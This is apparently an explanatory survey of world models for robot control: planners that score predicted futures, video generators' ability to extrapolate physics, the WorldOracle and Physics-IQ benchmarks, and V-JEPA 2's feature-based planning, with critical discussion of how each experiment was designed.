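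The planner computes this score after 8 commands and again after all 16, then adds the two scores, which favours sequences that succeed early. It starts with a sequence from a direct policy trained on 300 expert runs and improves it using the gradient of the score. The robot executes four commands before planning again.

The main comparison is with a video model that generates the future frame. The question-answering model then answers the same questions about that frame, and a planner uses the answers as its score. The table gives average success over 50 runs of each task.

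| Success in simulation (%) | Direct policy | Planning with generated frames | Planning with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing two blocks together (5 tasks) | 14.4 | 45.2 | 81.6 |
| Stacking cubes (3 tasks) | 45.3 | 46.7 | 76.0 |
| Two pushes in a row (4 tasks) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 56.0 |
| Pushing, with new block colours (2 tasks) | 54.0 | 61.0 | 82.0 |
| Stacking, with a new background (2 tasks) | 56.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 |

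Planning with answers improved on the direct policy in every row. Extra training data could explain part of that gain, since the direct policy learned only from the expert runs. But a policy trained by offline reinforcement learning with the extra data averaged only 9.2% on pushing and 16.0% on stacking. The rows with new colours and backgrounds are harder to interpret. The direct policy did far better at pushing with new colours than with familiar ones, so those two tasks were probably easier.

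The comparison with generated frames is not tightly controlled. The video model was a separate network without PaliGemma's pretraining. Its planner sampled 16 sequences in each of 10 rounds instead of following a gradient, because generating each frame was slow. The model that answered questions about its frames had been trained on the simulator's own images, so a small flaw in a generated frame could lead to a wrong answer. The lower success rates show that this way of using video works worse, but any of these differences could account for much of the gap. A better test would have given both models the same planner and number of candidates.

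Berg and colleagues also tried two well-known systems that predict learned features. Dreamer succeeded in 1.3% of runs and TD-MPC2 in about 10%. Both normally learn by practising in the environment with frequent rewards, but in this experiment they had only recordings and a reward for finishing. When the researchers let Dreamer practise from a fixed starting position with frequent rewards, it succeeded every time, so its earlier failure had more to do with the training conditions than with predicting features.

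Planning with answers is also slow. On one graphics processor, the gradient method takes 1.56 seconds to plan, but the four commands it then executes last only 0.4 seconds. Random sampling worked almost perfectly for reaching a block or separating two blocks, but it used 5,760 candidates per plan, which would take over three minutes at the measured speed. The model also predicts only what the questions cover, so if they concern only whether the peach is in the bowl, the planner gets no warning that the bowl is about to fall off the table.

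### Simulated balls

Robots often meet speeds, sizes and combinations of objects that their training data didn't include. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether video generators learn laws of motion that carry over to such cases. The team trained generators from scratch on videos from a simple two-dimensional simulator. One set of videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, another two balls colliding, and a third a ball falling along a curve. The generator received the first three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and had to produce the rest. A program then measured the balls' speeds in the generated video.

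The generators were almost perfect within the training range. For constant motion, the largest generator trained on all the scenarios, with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos, had an average speed error of 0.012, compared with the measuring program's own error of 0.010. The generator's error was 0.427 when the balls were faster, slower, larger or smaller than any in training. More data and larger models reduced error within the training range but had no consistent effect on error outside it.

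The generators seemed to copy similar training videos instead of applying a rule. In one experiment, the training videos showed only fast balls, moving either left or right. Given a slow ball moving right, the generator sometimes made it turn around, apparently because a video of a ball moving left was the closest match. In another, all the training balls were red and all the squares were blue. When the first frames showed a red square, the generator turned it into a ball. The training videos fit both the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that red objects are balls, but the generator never followed the first rule in 1,400 tests. Similar tests with other pairs of properties showed that colour had the most influence on the match, followed by size, speed and shape.

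Filling gaps inside the training range was easier. When training left out a wide band of speeds, the generator made balls in that band move at speeds closer to those it had learned. When the gap was narrower, it usually kept the right speed.

The model also did well on new combinations of familiar objects, once it had trained on enough other combinations. Kang and colleagues made scenes with a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and walls, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. With 6 combinations in training, people judged 67% of the test videos physically abnormal. The share fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. The amount of training video also grew, from 600,000 to 6 million clips, so the experiment doesn't separate variety from quantity. However, the share of abnormal videos barely changed on combinations from training, from 3% to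 2%, which suggests that variety mattered more.

### Extrapolation since 2024

Later work has found two ways to improve extrapolation by giving the model some of the physics. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) used one of them, rewarding a pretrained generator for videos in which objects accelerate at a constant rate, as they do when falling or sliding down a ramp. On higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than those in training, this version did better than one with ordinary fine-tuning.

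Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, build the physics into the network. They used Kang and colleagues' simulator with five kinds of motion. A standard video generator trained on it again failed outside the training range, where its average position error was 0.369, compared with 0.069 inside the range. The error of their model, Latent Dynamics Reasoning, rose only from 0.044 to 0.057.

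Latent Dynamics Reasoning reduces each frame to a set of positions and sizes. From the first three frames it computes velocity and acceleration by subtraction, and then repeats three steps:

*new acceleration = old acceleration + f*
*new velocity = old velocity + new acceleration*
*new position = old position + new velocity*

The network learns only *f*, the change in acceleration. If a ball is at 10, 12 and 15 in the first three frames, its velocities are 2 and 3 and its acceleration is 1. With *f* = 0, the next velocity is 4 and the next position is 19.

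Constant speed and free fall both have *f* = 0, so the model has almost nothing to learn in these cases and its success is unsurprising. Collisions and bounces are better evidence, because *f* has to change suddenly. On collisions, the model's error outside the training range was 0.078, compared with 0.191 for the standard generator. Removing either the three steps or the compact description of the frame made extrapolation several times worse. The model also draws each future frame by moving the pixels of an earlier one, so a blue square can't easily turn into a ball. This works for a few simple shapes on a plain background, but positions and sizes alone are not enough to describe a kitchen.

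Other researchers looked for information about physics inside pretrained video generators. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that a generator's internal activity can indicate whether an event is physically plausible, even when the generator's own video breaks the physical law involved. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) found that simple probes could read speed, direction, momentum and gravity from three open generators. Its researchers also went beyond the maze experiment by changing the internal activity along the direction the probe had found, which let them steer the motion in the generated video. Even so, having this information inside the network wasn't enough to make the videos physically consistent.

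The biggest update to the 2024 findings came in November 2026 with *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained video generators, each on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. The generators received the ceiling's movement as an input and learned with their ordinary training objective, which contained no equation of motion. Before fine-tuning, none could produce a normal swing.

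Afterwards, the best generator, Wan, had an average horizontal error of 18.7 millimetres over 12 seconds, less than the width of a pixel. When the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking partway through, Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases. Five of the six generators also learned that wide swings take longer than narrow ones, although the difference in duration is only about 7% between 10 and 60 degrees and wide swings were rare in the training videos.

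Four of the generators extrapolated to pendulums shorter and longer than any in the fine-tuning videos. Wan's typical error in the implied length was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14–17% away, so Wan wasn't just copying the closest example. This differs from what Kang and colleagues found, probably because of pretraining. Two models trained from scratch on the same videos fitted familiar cases about twice as accurately as Wan, but they extrapolated to new lengths less than half the time. When given a scene with three hanging objects, these two models merged the objects into one in the middle, where the lamp had always been in the training videos.

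The comparison is flawed because the models trained from scratch were also much smaller than Wan, so size may have affected the results. "New" here means new to the fine-tuning videos. Wan's pretraining videos may have included swinging lamps of every length, and Kang and colleagues trained from scratch to rule out that kind of exposure. This may not matter much for a robot, since it benefits from the pretraining either way.

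Some failures came from misinterpreting the starting situation. Given a single frame of a lamp released at 60 degrees, the video generator Hunyuan left the lamp hanging motionless in the air. Given two seconds of video ending in the same position, it generated a proper swing. Impacts remained a problem even with more preceding video. When a version of Wan generated a tall block rocking on the floor, the block lost only 31% as much speed at each impact as it should have. Grasping and placing objects also depend on brief contacts like these.

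### What one base model leaves open

Every version of BAGEL started from the same weights and trained on the same problems, so the format of the worked solutions caused the differences between them. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between a video generator and a language model from different companies. However, drawing an image also takes far more computation than writing a row of symbols, and the images give the network more to learn from during training, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from the geometry in the pictures.

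The result could also depend on BAGEL, which is a small model. The leading models of January 2026 did better at rearranging objects and at Sokoban without drawing anything or training on the tasks. With a stronger language model, written states might work on cube stacks too. Better image generation could instead favor visual predictions, for example on the photographs.

*VBVR Pro BAGEL*, the page for one of the VBVR-Pro project's models, reports a later comparison of more than 30 generators of images, video, or text mixed with images. Video did best on tasks that required tracking a changing scene, and text mixed with images was an alternative that needed less computation. The intermediate images mattered more than the written reasoning between them. This makes it less likely that images help only BAGEL.

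The tasks cover only a narrow range of what an embodied agent may need to predict. Folded paper, stacked cubes and bouncing balls follow exact rules that a program can check, which makes clean experiments possible. But the tasks don't require a model to predict things like how hard a gripper can squeeze a peach before it bruises.

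## Predicted video compared with what really happened

A program can check a folded sheet or a swinging lamp against exact rules, but no simple formula gives the position of a peach after a gripper closes on it. The most direct check is to film a real robot carrying out the action. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings to test models that generate video from motor commands. Each model receives the first frame and the commands from a recording, and a program compares the generated video with the recording.

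### From motor commands to video

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *World Model for Robot Learning* that a realistic video is of little use for control if it doesn't match the robot's commands. Researchers usually build action-conditioned video models by adapting general video generators.

1. An encoder compresses the first frame. In the NVIDIA model that *Cosmos 3* (2026) introduces, each list of numbers, or token, stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 832 by 480 pixels becomes 390 tokens. In video, each token also covers four frames.
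2. The model fills the places of the future frames with random noise and takes in the motor commands.
3. A network removes the noise over several passes, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.
4. The end of the new video becomes the start of the next stretch, and the process repeats with the next commands.

To learn the third step, the network practises on recordings. Training mixes the encoded real frames *x* with noise *ε*:

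*x̃ = (1 − σ)·x + σ·ε*

The network receives *x̃*, the noise level *σ* and the commands, and learns to predict *v = ε − x*. Subtracting *σ·v* from *x̃* gives back the clean frames. For example, if one number in *x* is 2, its noise is −1 and *σ* is 0.5, then *x̃* is 0.5, *v* is −3, and *x̃ − σ·v* = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. When *x̃* is almost pure noise, the network's prediction is only rough, so it removes the noise in small steps.

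In ordinary training the network continues real frames, but in a rollout it continues its own, which contain small flaws. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) describes a model for two-armed robots whose developers deliberately damage the earlier frames during training to prepare it for these flaws. In *DreamDojo* (2026), Gao, Liang and colleagues instead train a fast version of their model on frames it has generated itself.

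### Three ways to inject the commands

The three models differ most in how the commands enter the network. The table describes the versions that Duan and colleagues tested.

| | Cosmos 3 | DreamDojo | GE-Sim 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the command | Movement since the previous frame | Movement since the start of a block of four commands | Position of each gripper at each moment |
| How it enters the network | As extra tokens | By rescaling and shifting the network's internal values | As a picture, stacked on the noisy frames |
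| Frames generated at a time | 16 | 12 | 25 |
| Earlier frames the model receives | 1 | 1 | 4 |

For a two-armed robot, each Cosmos 3 command has 20 numbers. Each arm has three for movement, six for rotation and one for how far its gripper is open. A matrix specific to the type of robot turns these numbers into a token, and the network's attention layers relate that token to the tokens for the frames. Because commands are tokens, the network can start from noisy commands and denoise them, so the same model can also serve as a policy.

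DreamDojo's encoder compresses four frames into one, so Gao and colleagues group the commands in fours and give each group only to the frames it affects. The simpler method gives every frame the whole sequence, including later commands. The researchers changed one thing at a time in the same base model and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels when the squared pixel error falls to a tenth. Grouping the commands raised PSNR by 1.1 decibels on ordinary demonstrations. On a set of unusual actions, such as reaching for an object and missing it, PSNR rose by 1.3 decibels, which means about a quarter less squared error. Switching from absolute to relative poses raised PSNR by only 0.3 decibels on the demonstrations and by almost nothing on the unusual actions.

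GE-Sim 2.0 converts the commands into a picture for each future frame and each camera. A program works out where the gripper will appear and draws a filled circle there, larger when the gripper is nearer the camera and lighter when it is more open. Coloured lines show which way the gripper points. This picture, called a pose map, lines up with the frame pixel by pixel. A second map gives six numbers for every pixel, describing where the camera is and which direction that pixel faces. This second map matters most for the cameras on the robot's wrists, because they move with the gripper and so it hardly moves in their images.

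A pose map already accounts for how distance from the camera affects movement in the image, so the network does not have to calculate it. With a focal length of 400 pixels, a gripper that moves two centimetres sideways shifts 16 pixels in the image if it is half a metre from the camera, but only 8 pixels if it is a metre away. Cosmos 3 and DreamDojo have to learn this relationship from examples. However, a pose map requires an accurately calibrated camera. For one of the robots in WorldOracle, the public training data included only joint angles, so Duan and colleagues had to reconstruct the gripper poses and camera positions.

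The pose map also provides part of the prediction, because it shows where the gripper will be in every frame. GE-Sim 2.0 only has to draw an arm around the gripper, but the map contains no information about the peach.

### How WorldOracle scores a video

WorldOracle, released in October 2026, has four tasks, each with a different kind of physics: picking up fruit (rigid objects), hanging towels (cloth), pouring coloured water (liquid) and opening or closing drawers (jointed objects). The recordings show a two-armed AgiBot G2 robot, a pair of YAM robot arms and human hands. In 275 of the 335 recordings, people did the task by hand or controlled the robot remotely. In the other 60, a trained policy controlled the G2, with the hesitations and corrections typical of such policies.

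Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts at the task. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated recordings fail. These failures matter because a model that always predicted success would do well on a test made only of successful demonstrations.

There are four scores, each from 0 to 100:

- Physical state correctness measures whether each attempt ends in the right state. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looks at the last real frame of the attempt and writes short statements, such as "The banana is on the table." It then checks each statement against the matching generated frame.
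- Spatial alignment measures whether the arms and objects are in the right places throughout. A program finds each one in the generated frame by matching visual features and measures how far it is from its real position.
- Key area fidelity compares the appearance of the arms and objects with the real frame and ignores the background.
- Multi-view coherence measures the alignment of the arms across three cameras, for models that generate all three views.

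The overall score is the average of the first three. To check the scores against human judgement, Duan and colleagues showed 119 people pairs of generated videos beside the real one. Participants preferred the higher-scoring video in 88–93% of comparisons, depending on the measure. That supports using the scores to rank models, but it doesn't establish how accurate a video with a score of 50 is. For physical state correctness, a 50 probably indicates less accuracy than the number suggests.

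GPT-5.5 scores leniently because it is instructed to give a zero only for clear contradictions, and to treat a drawer as closed unless there is strong evidence that it is open. A vague image can therefore pass. JointControlVideo, a model for human hands, got 55.5 for physical state over the first 30 seconds and 56.3 over whole recordings, while its key area fidelity fell from 20.5 to 8.1. It seems unlikely that the model kept predicting outcomes equally well while the hands and objects became unrecognisable. Duan and colleagues also tried replacing the real final frame of an attempt with the real final frame of the previous attempt. The score fell by only 68%, even though they had chosen statements that were supposed to be false of the earlier frame. A video in which nothing happens could therefore still earn some credit, so it would be useful to add the score of a frozen first frame to the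 leaderboard.

### A missed grasp shown as a success

Duan and colleagues open with a failure on the fruit task. The real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but the generated video shows it lifting the fruit.

Suppose there is a peach on a table, and a robot arm receives commands to lower its gripper, close it and raise it. In the recording, the fingers close just beside the peach, which stays where it is. In the generated video, the arm makes the same movement, but the peach comes up with it.

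GPT-5.5 checks three statements. "The peach is on the table" is false in the generated frame, but the statements about the banana and the apple are true, so physical state correctness is 67. For spatial alignment, the program finds the peach 100 pixels from its real position. When the match is confident, an object gets full marks up to 30 pixels, and the score falls linearly to zero at 150, so the peach gets (150 − 100)/120, or 42 out of 100. If the arm gets 100 and the peach is the only object counted, the frame gets 71. Both scores look respectable, even though the video is wrong about the only thing the robot was trying to change.

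The mistake also affects the next attempt. The operator sees that the gripper is empty, opens it and tries again. The model receives these new commands with an image of the gripper holding a peach, so its video will probably show the peach dropping. If the second attempt succeeds both in reality and in the video, the two agree again, and the score recovers even though the model hasn't corrected anything. A planner that relied on this video to choose a grasp would pick one that misses.

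A generated video can score high on one measure and low on another. In one drawer recording, the generated arm followed the real one well enough to score 80.8 for spatial alignment, but the video left open a drawer that the robot had closed and scored 0 for physical state correctness. In a towel recording, the video correctly showed the gripper holding the yellow towel and scored 100 for physical state correctness, but it showed the arm and towel in the wrong places and scored 9.7 for spatial alignment.

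### Tracking the arm and predicting the object

Every model scored higher on spatial alignment for the arms than for the objects, with both robots and with human hands. On the G2, over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the arms and 45.4 on the objects. IRASim, an older and much smaller model, scored 78.8 and 29.1.

This is expected, because the commands specify how the arm will move, while the model has to work out the object's motion from contact, weight and friction. The arm score therefore mostly measures whether the model follows commands, so only the object score tests its predictions. Multi-view coherence has the same limitation because it covers only the arms. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 97.5 on that measure, which is impressive rendering, but the pose maps had already given the model the gripper's position in all three views.

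But GE-Sim 2.0's lead comes from objects as well as arms. Its overall spatial alignment was 81.4, roughly the average of its arm and object scores. Since the arm score can't exceed 100, the object score must be at least about 63, well above Cosmos 3's 45.4. GE-Sim 2.0 also had the best physical state correctness on the G2 over the first 30 seconds, with 72.5. The next best model, IRASim, scored 55.6.

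That second advantage disappeared in recordings where a policy controlled the robot. IRASim scored 62.2 for physical state and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57.0, each with an uncertainty of about ±7 points, so neither is clearly better. GE-Sim 2.0 still led by 27 points in spatial alignment. Better control of where the arm goes evidently doesn't guarantee better prediction of its effect on the object.

The size of the object seems to matter more than the kind of physics. Models generally did well at pouring water, which sounds difficult, and badly at picking fruit. Duan and colleagues suggest that a cup is large and easy to locate, while a piece of fruit needs a precise grasp. Models can also miss effects that happen far from the gripper. In an example from GE-Sim 2.0's developers, a robot unplugs a desk lamp. Their model's video shows the lamp going out, but the lamp stays lit in the videos from DreamDojo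 and another model, Ctrl-World.

### Whether the models are biased towards success

Models are usually thought to predict grasps that didn't happen because robot recordings mostly show success. Gao and colleagues blame training on expert demonstrations for models' poor responses to unusual actions. If the object almost always rises after the gripper closes in the training data, a model can learn that sequence and ignore the few millimetres that separate a grasp from a miss.

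Someone could test this explanation by checking whether false successes outnumber false failures. About 20% of the attempts in WorldOracle's training recordings for the G2 are failed or imperfect, compared with the 40% that fail in the test. Suppose a model can't tell a grasp from a miss and shows success in 80% of attempts, as in its training data. It would show a false success in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the test attempts and a false failure in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. A model that was inaccurate but not biased toward either outcome would make the two mistakes about equally often.

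Duan and colleagues included failures in the training data so that models could learn what bad actions do. They don't report false successes and false failures separately, and they didn't train a model without the failure data for comparison. Their example shows that false successes happen, but not that they are more common than false failures or that the training data causes them.

Other evidence is mixed. GE-Sim 2.0's developers ran a robot policy inside several world models and compared the outcomes with those on a real robot. Ctrl-World showed a success in only a quarter of the cases where the real robot succeeded, the opposite of a bias towards success. Poor video may be the reason, because an object that smears or vanishes can't end up in the right place. GE-Sim 2.0, which had trained on failures as well as successes, showed a success in 82% of the cases where the real robot succeeded.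 But the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether the training data made the difference.

Gao and colleagues first trained their model on up to 44,711 hours of first-person video of people, who do far more varied things than robots in demonstrations. This video has no motor commands, so a second network substituted 32 numbers summarising the change between each pair of frames. In a comparison of training collections, using all the human video raised PSNR on unusual actions from 20.5 to 20.9 decibels. It helped about as much on ordinary actions with new objects, from 20.6 to 21.0, so the gain isn't specific to unusual actions. PSNR over a whole frame is also a poor way to detect whether a small object such as a peach has moved, because the object takes up so little of the picture.

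A fairly simple experiment would settle whether a bias towards success in the training data explains these errors. Researchers could train the same model on datasets with 0%, 20% and 40% failures, then count each version's false successes and false failures. Until someone does this, the explanation is plausible but has little direct support.

### From thirty seconds to two minutes

The clearest result in WorldOracle is how quickly most of the models get worse. The table shows overall scores for the human-operated G2 recordings, which last 119 seconds on average. The scores for whole recordings include the first 30 seconds, so they understate the decline. The last column roughly estimates the score after the first 30 seconds, assuming the scored moments are evenly spread.

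| Overall score on the AgiBot G2 | First 30 seconds | Whole recording | After 30 seconds (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 60 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 17 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 19 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 24 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 30 |

Cosmos 3 ranks second after 30 seconds but last over whole recordings, where its score is half as high. Most of the decline is in spatial alignment, which falls from 67.4 to 25.3, while physical state correctness falls from 53.1 to 33.4. Someone using the short test to choose a model for a long task would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

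*DreamDojo* reports more than a minute of real-time interaction "without degradation". The video may look as good throughout, but it matches reality less well over time. In Gao and colleagues' one-minute rollouts, PSNR was 14.1 decibels for the full model and 13.1 for the fast version, compared with about 21 in their tests on shorter clips of other scenes.

Compounding errors are the obvious cause, and the form of the commands may make them worse. Cosmos 3 and DreamDojo receive commands as relative movements, so if the model draws the arm too far to the left, the next movement starts from the wrong place. If each command added half a millimetre of error, at ten commands a second, the arm would be about 17 millimetres off after two minutes if the errors were random, and 60 centimetres off if they all went the same way. GE-Sim 2.0's pose maps prevent this kind of drift by giving the gripper's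 true position in every frame. The relative commands that helped DreamDojo a little on short clips could therefore make its predictions worse on long ones.

But Ctrl-World also receives absolute positions, along with six earlier frames, and it still fell from 49.6 to 30.4. So neither absolute positions nor a longer memory is enough to prevent a drop. GE-Sim 2.0 also generates more frames at a time, so it builds on its own output less often, and it was trained on damaged frames. Duan and colleagues say their comparison can't identify which of these differences is responsible.

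The models also had unequal training before they saw the G2. All five trained on the same 30 hours of G2 recordings, but the version of GE-Sim 2.0 that Duan and colleagues started from had already specialised in the AgiBot G1, the G2's close relative. DreamDojo and Cosmos 3 had trained on several kinds of robot, including AgiBot's. On the YAM arms, GE-Sim 2.0's lead over the next best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from about 20 points to less than 7. Over whole YAM recordings, Cosmos 3 scored higher than GE-Sim 2.0 on physical state correctness, 62.9 to 49.4, although the lenient scoring makes that hard to interpret.

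The scores for different bodies aren't comparable, because the YAM models trained on public recordings with different scenes and the models for human hands had no additional training. The best overall score for hands was 44.4 over the first 30 seconds and 29.4 over whole recordings. These scores are discouraging for camera glasses that would predict what the wearer's hands are about to do, but some training on similar recordings might improve them a lot.

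AgiBot also has a conflict of interest. It makes the G2, collected the training recordings for it, led the work on WorldOracle and is behind GE-Sim 2.0. Liliang Chen and Nan Wang worked on both the model and the benchmark. NVIDIA, the other company involved, developed Cosmos 3 and contributed to WorldOracle. Several of DreamDojo's researchers also helped to build the benchmark, which ranked DreamDojo well below GE-Sim 2.0. Their involvement makes deliberate favouritism less likely, but the choice of robot still favours AgiBot's model, as the YAM results suggest. The recordings and scoring code are public, so an independent group could repeat the test on a robot that none of the models has trained on.

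GE-Sim 2.0's developers found a similar pattern in an earlier test. Over 50 seconds of video from the head camera, their model's PSNR fell from 24.8 to 21.1 decibels, while Ctrl-World and DreamDojo ended at 16.2 and 15.4. Since the same company ran both tests, this result is weaker confirmation than an outside replication would be.

### Filmed physics experiments

The same commands can have different results, so a model that shows a success when the robot failed isn't necessarily wrong about the chance of success. WorldOracle compares each generated video with only one real execution, so it can't distinguish prediction errors from chance variation in the results.

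Physics-IQ, an older benchmark without robots, deals with this by repeating each experiment and filming both runs. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced it to test whether video generators learn physics or only realistic appearance. Its 66 experiments cover solid objects, fluids, heat, light and magnetism, with scenes such as falling dominoes or a teapot turning in front of a mirror. Three cameras filmed each run, which makes 396 eight-second videos. The model receives a description and either the frame at the three-second mark or the video up to that point, and generates the remaining five seconds.

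A program then marks which pixels change in the real and generated videos and measures how well the two areas overlap. One measure compares where things move, a second where and when, and a third where and how much. A fourth compares the pixels directly. The model's result is judged against the overlap between the two real takes. If the takes overlap by 0.8 and the generated video overlaps with the first take by 0.4, the model has achieved half of the possible overlap.

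The first results, in January 2025, showed that how realistic a video looked was largely unrelated to its physical accuracy. A generator could produce convincing video of events that would not have happened. This finding influenced later work, and developers began using the benchmark to guide their models, so the benchmark's flaws mattered more.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found flaws in more than half of the 198 test videos. The descriptions of 69 videos were unclear or wrong. One described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without giving its speed, so a model could reasonably show the ball stopping before it reached the duck. In 59 videos, the scoring program also counted movement unrelated to the experiment. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and removed the irrelevant movement.

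They also changed how the results combine. The original score added up the overlaps for all the experiments before dividing, which gave some experiments more weight than others. Suppose a generated video overlaps by 0.4 in each of two experiments, and the real takes overlap by 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The original method gives 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. The new one scores the experiments separately, as 0.5 and 1, and averages them to get 0.75. This raised every model's score but left the ranking alone. The better descriptions and cleaner recordings did change it:

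| Place | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Wan 2.2 | Grok Imagine Video or HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
| 2nd | Grok Imagine Video or HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Grok Imagine Video or HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
| 3rd | Grok Imagine Video or HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Wan 2.2 |
| 4th | P-Video | Cosmos 3 Nano |
| 5th | Cosmos 3 Nano | Sora 2 |
| 6th | Sora 2 | P-Video |

Wan 2.2 was the only model to score lower overall on the corrected benchmark, apparently because some of its original lead came from the irrelevant movement. OpenAI's Sora 2 gained the most from the new descriptions, mainly because it stopped moving the camera. Camera movement shifts every pixel, which ruins the overlap even though it isn't a physics error. Sora 2 also did noticeably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so scores for commercial models may soon be out of date.

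Cosmos 3 Nano, in fourth place, is the version of Cosmos 3 that Duan and colleagues tested on robots. On Physics-IQ, it worked from a description instead of motor commands and predicted only five seconds of video, so its rank is weak evidence of how well it would predict two minutes of fruit picking. Physics-IQ's second take would still be worth copying. If AgiBot's robot replayed each set of commands from the same starting position, the differences between the two runs would show how much of the outcome any model could have predicted.

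## Planning experiments that choose actions by their predicted futures

WorldOracle tests predictions about commands that a robot has already carried out. A planner has to predict the results of many possible commands, then carry out only a few before replanning from a new camera image. VLWM searches over written plans in a similar way, but nobody carried out its plans. The planners below carried out their plans in simulators or on real robots.

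### The cross-entropy method

Many of these planners search with the cross-entropy method. In each round, the method draws actions from a normal distribution, then fits a new and usually narrower distribution to the actions with the best predicted results.

Suppose a gripper has to move 8 centimetres to the right to be above a peach, and the planner considers only sideways movements. The planner starts by sampling movements from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. For each sample, the world model predicts where the gripper will end up, and the planner scores the sample by the remaining distance to the peach.

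| Round | Sampled movements (cm) | Best two | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, −2, 1, 3, 5, 9 | 5 and 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.5, 6, 7.5, 8.1, 9.2, 10 | 7.5 and 8.1 | 7.8 | 0.3 |

After two rounds, the robot moves 7.8 centimetres. If the model overestimated every movement by a tenth, the search would settle near 7.3 centimetres, and the gripper would stop a little short. The planner would correct the error after the next image.

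Real actions are harder to search. A robot arm's command typically has seven numbers (three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper), so a sequence of ten commands has 70. Even with only two options for each number, there would be about 10²¹ sequences. Random samples are rarely close to a good sequence, and the method can only improve on what it has sampled.

### Early searches over generated video

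*Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang et al., 2023) introduced an influential early system that combines VLMs with a video model. A VLM proposes several next steps as phrases, the video model generates several possible results of each, and a VLM estimates how many steps remain before the goal. The planner extends the most promising video and repeats the process. A separate policy then turns the frames into motor commands.

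In simulation, the system grouped blocks by colour in 92% of trials, compared with 26% for the best of four other methods. It arranged blocks in a line in only 16% of trials, although 66% of its simulated video plans for that task showed a finished line. The gap is partly due to errors in the videos and partly because it is difficult for a robot to follow a video.

The search also tended to select videos containing the video model's errors, such as blocks that teleported to their target positions. Du and colleagues therefore discarded any video that raised the score by more than a fixed amount. This catches a block that jumps across the table, but probably not a gripper that seems to grasp a block it has narrowly missed.

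### V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) planned with predicted features instead of predicted video. Training the model in two stages let it learn mostly from video without robot commands.

In the first stage, an encoder and a predictor learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers hid parts of each clip and trained the predictor to fill in the features of the missing parts. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplied the correct features, which helps prevent feature collapse.

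In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a dataset of people remotely controlling Franka robot arms. The recordings included failed attempts, and the researchers used no labels for task or success. The predictor receives the features of the frames so far, the gripper's position and the next command, and predicts the features of the next frame. Training also penalises errors after two consecutive predicted steps to prepare the predictor for rollouts.

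To plan, the user supplies a photograph of the goal. The planner then looks for the commands *a₁, …, a_T* that minimise

*‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁*

where *s* is the gripper's state, *z* holds the current features and *z_g* those of the goal image. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The robot executes the first command and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested this model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, with no further training. One baseline was Octo, a direct policy that they fine-tuned on DROID. The other was an early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator, which they adapted to robot commands and tested in the second laboratory only. Each laboratory ran ten trials of each task.

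| Success (%) | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasping a cup | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| Grasping a box | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Moving a held cup | 75 | 15 | not reported |
| Moving a held box | 75 | 70 | not reported |
| Picking up and placing a cup | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| Picking up and placing a box | 65 | 10 | 0 |

V-JEPA 2-AC did much better than Octo on most tasks that involve an object. It succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, which is strange because placing requires a grasp. The tasks used different goal images and perhaps different starting positions, so they may not get harder from row to row. Octo was also a fairly weak baseline, and newer direct policies do much better at similar tasks.

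The predictions did not have to be exact, because the robot could correct for errors by replanning after every movement. In one reaching example, the correct command was a movement of 10 centimetres, but the model gave its best score to one of about 5 centimetres in the same direction. The robot still came within 4 centimetres of the goal every time in the reaching tests.

Speed was the clearest difference from generated video. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose a command, while Cosmos took 4 minutes on the same type of graphics processor. V-JEPA 2-AC also made 8,000 predictions per command, compared with 800 for Cosmos, so each prediction was about 150 times faster. It is faster because its network is much smaller and it avoids the repeated passes that a diffusion model needs to remove noise. Compact features don't explain the speed, since each frame becomes a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408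 numbers per cell, about 360,000 in all, while the image has about 197,000.

The comparison is weaker evidence about whether features predict objects better than video does, because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from and its planner measured distances in the compressed space of a video generator. Those distances may be a poor way to score candidates even when the predicted video is right.

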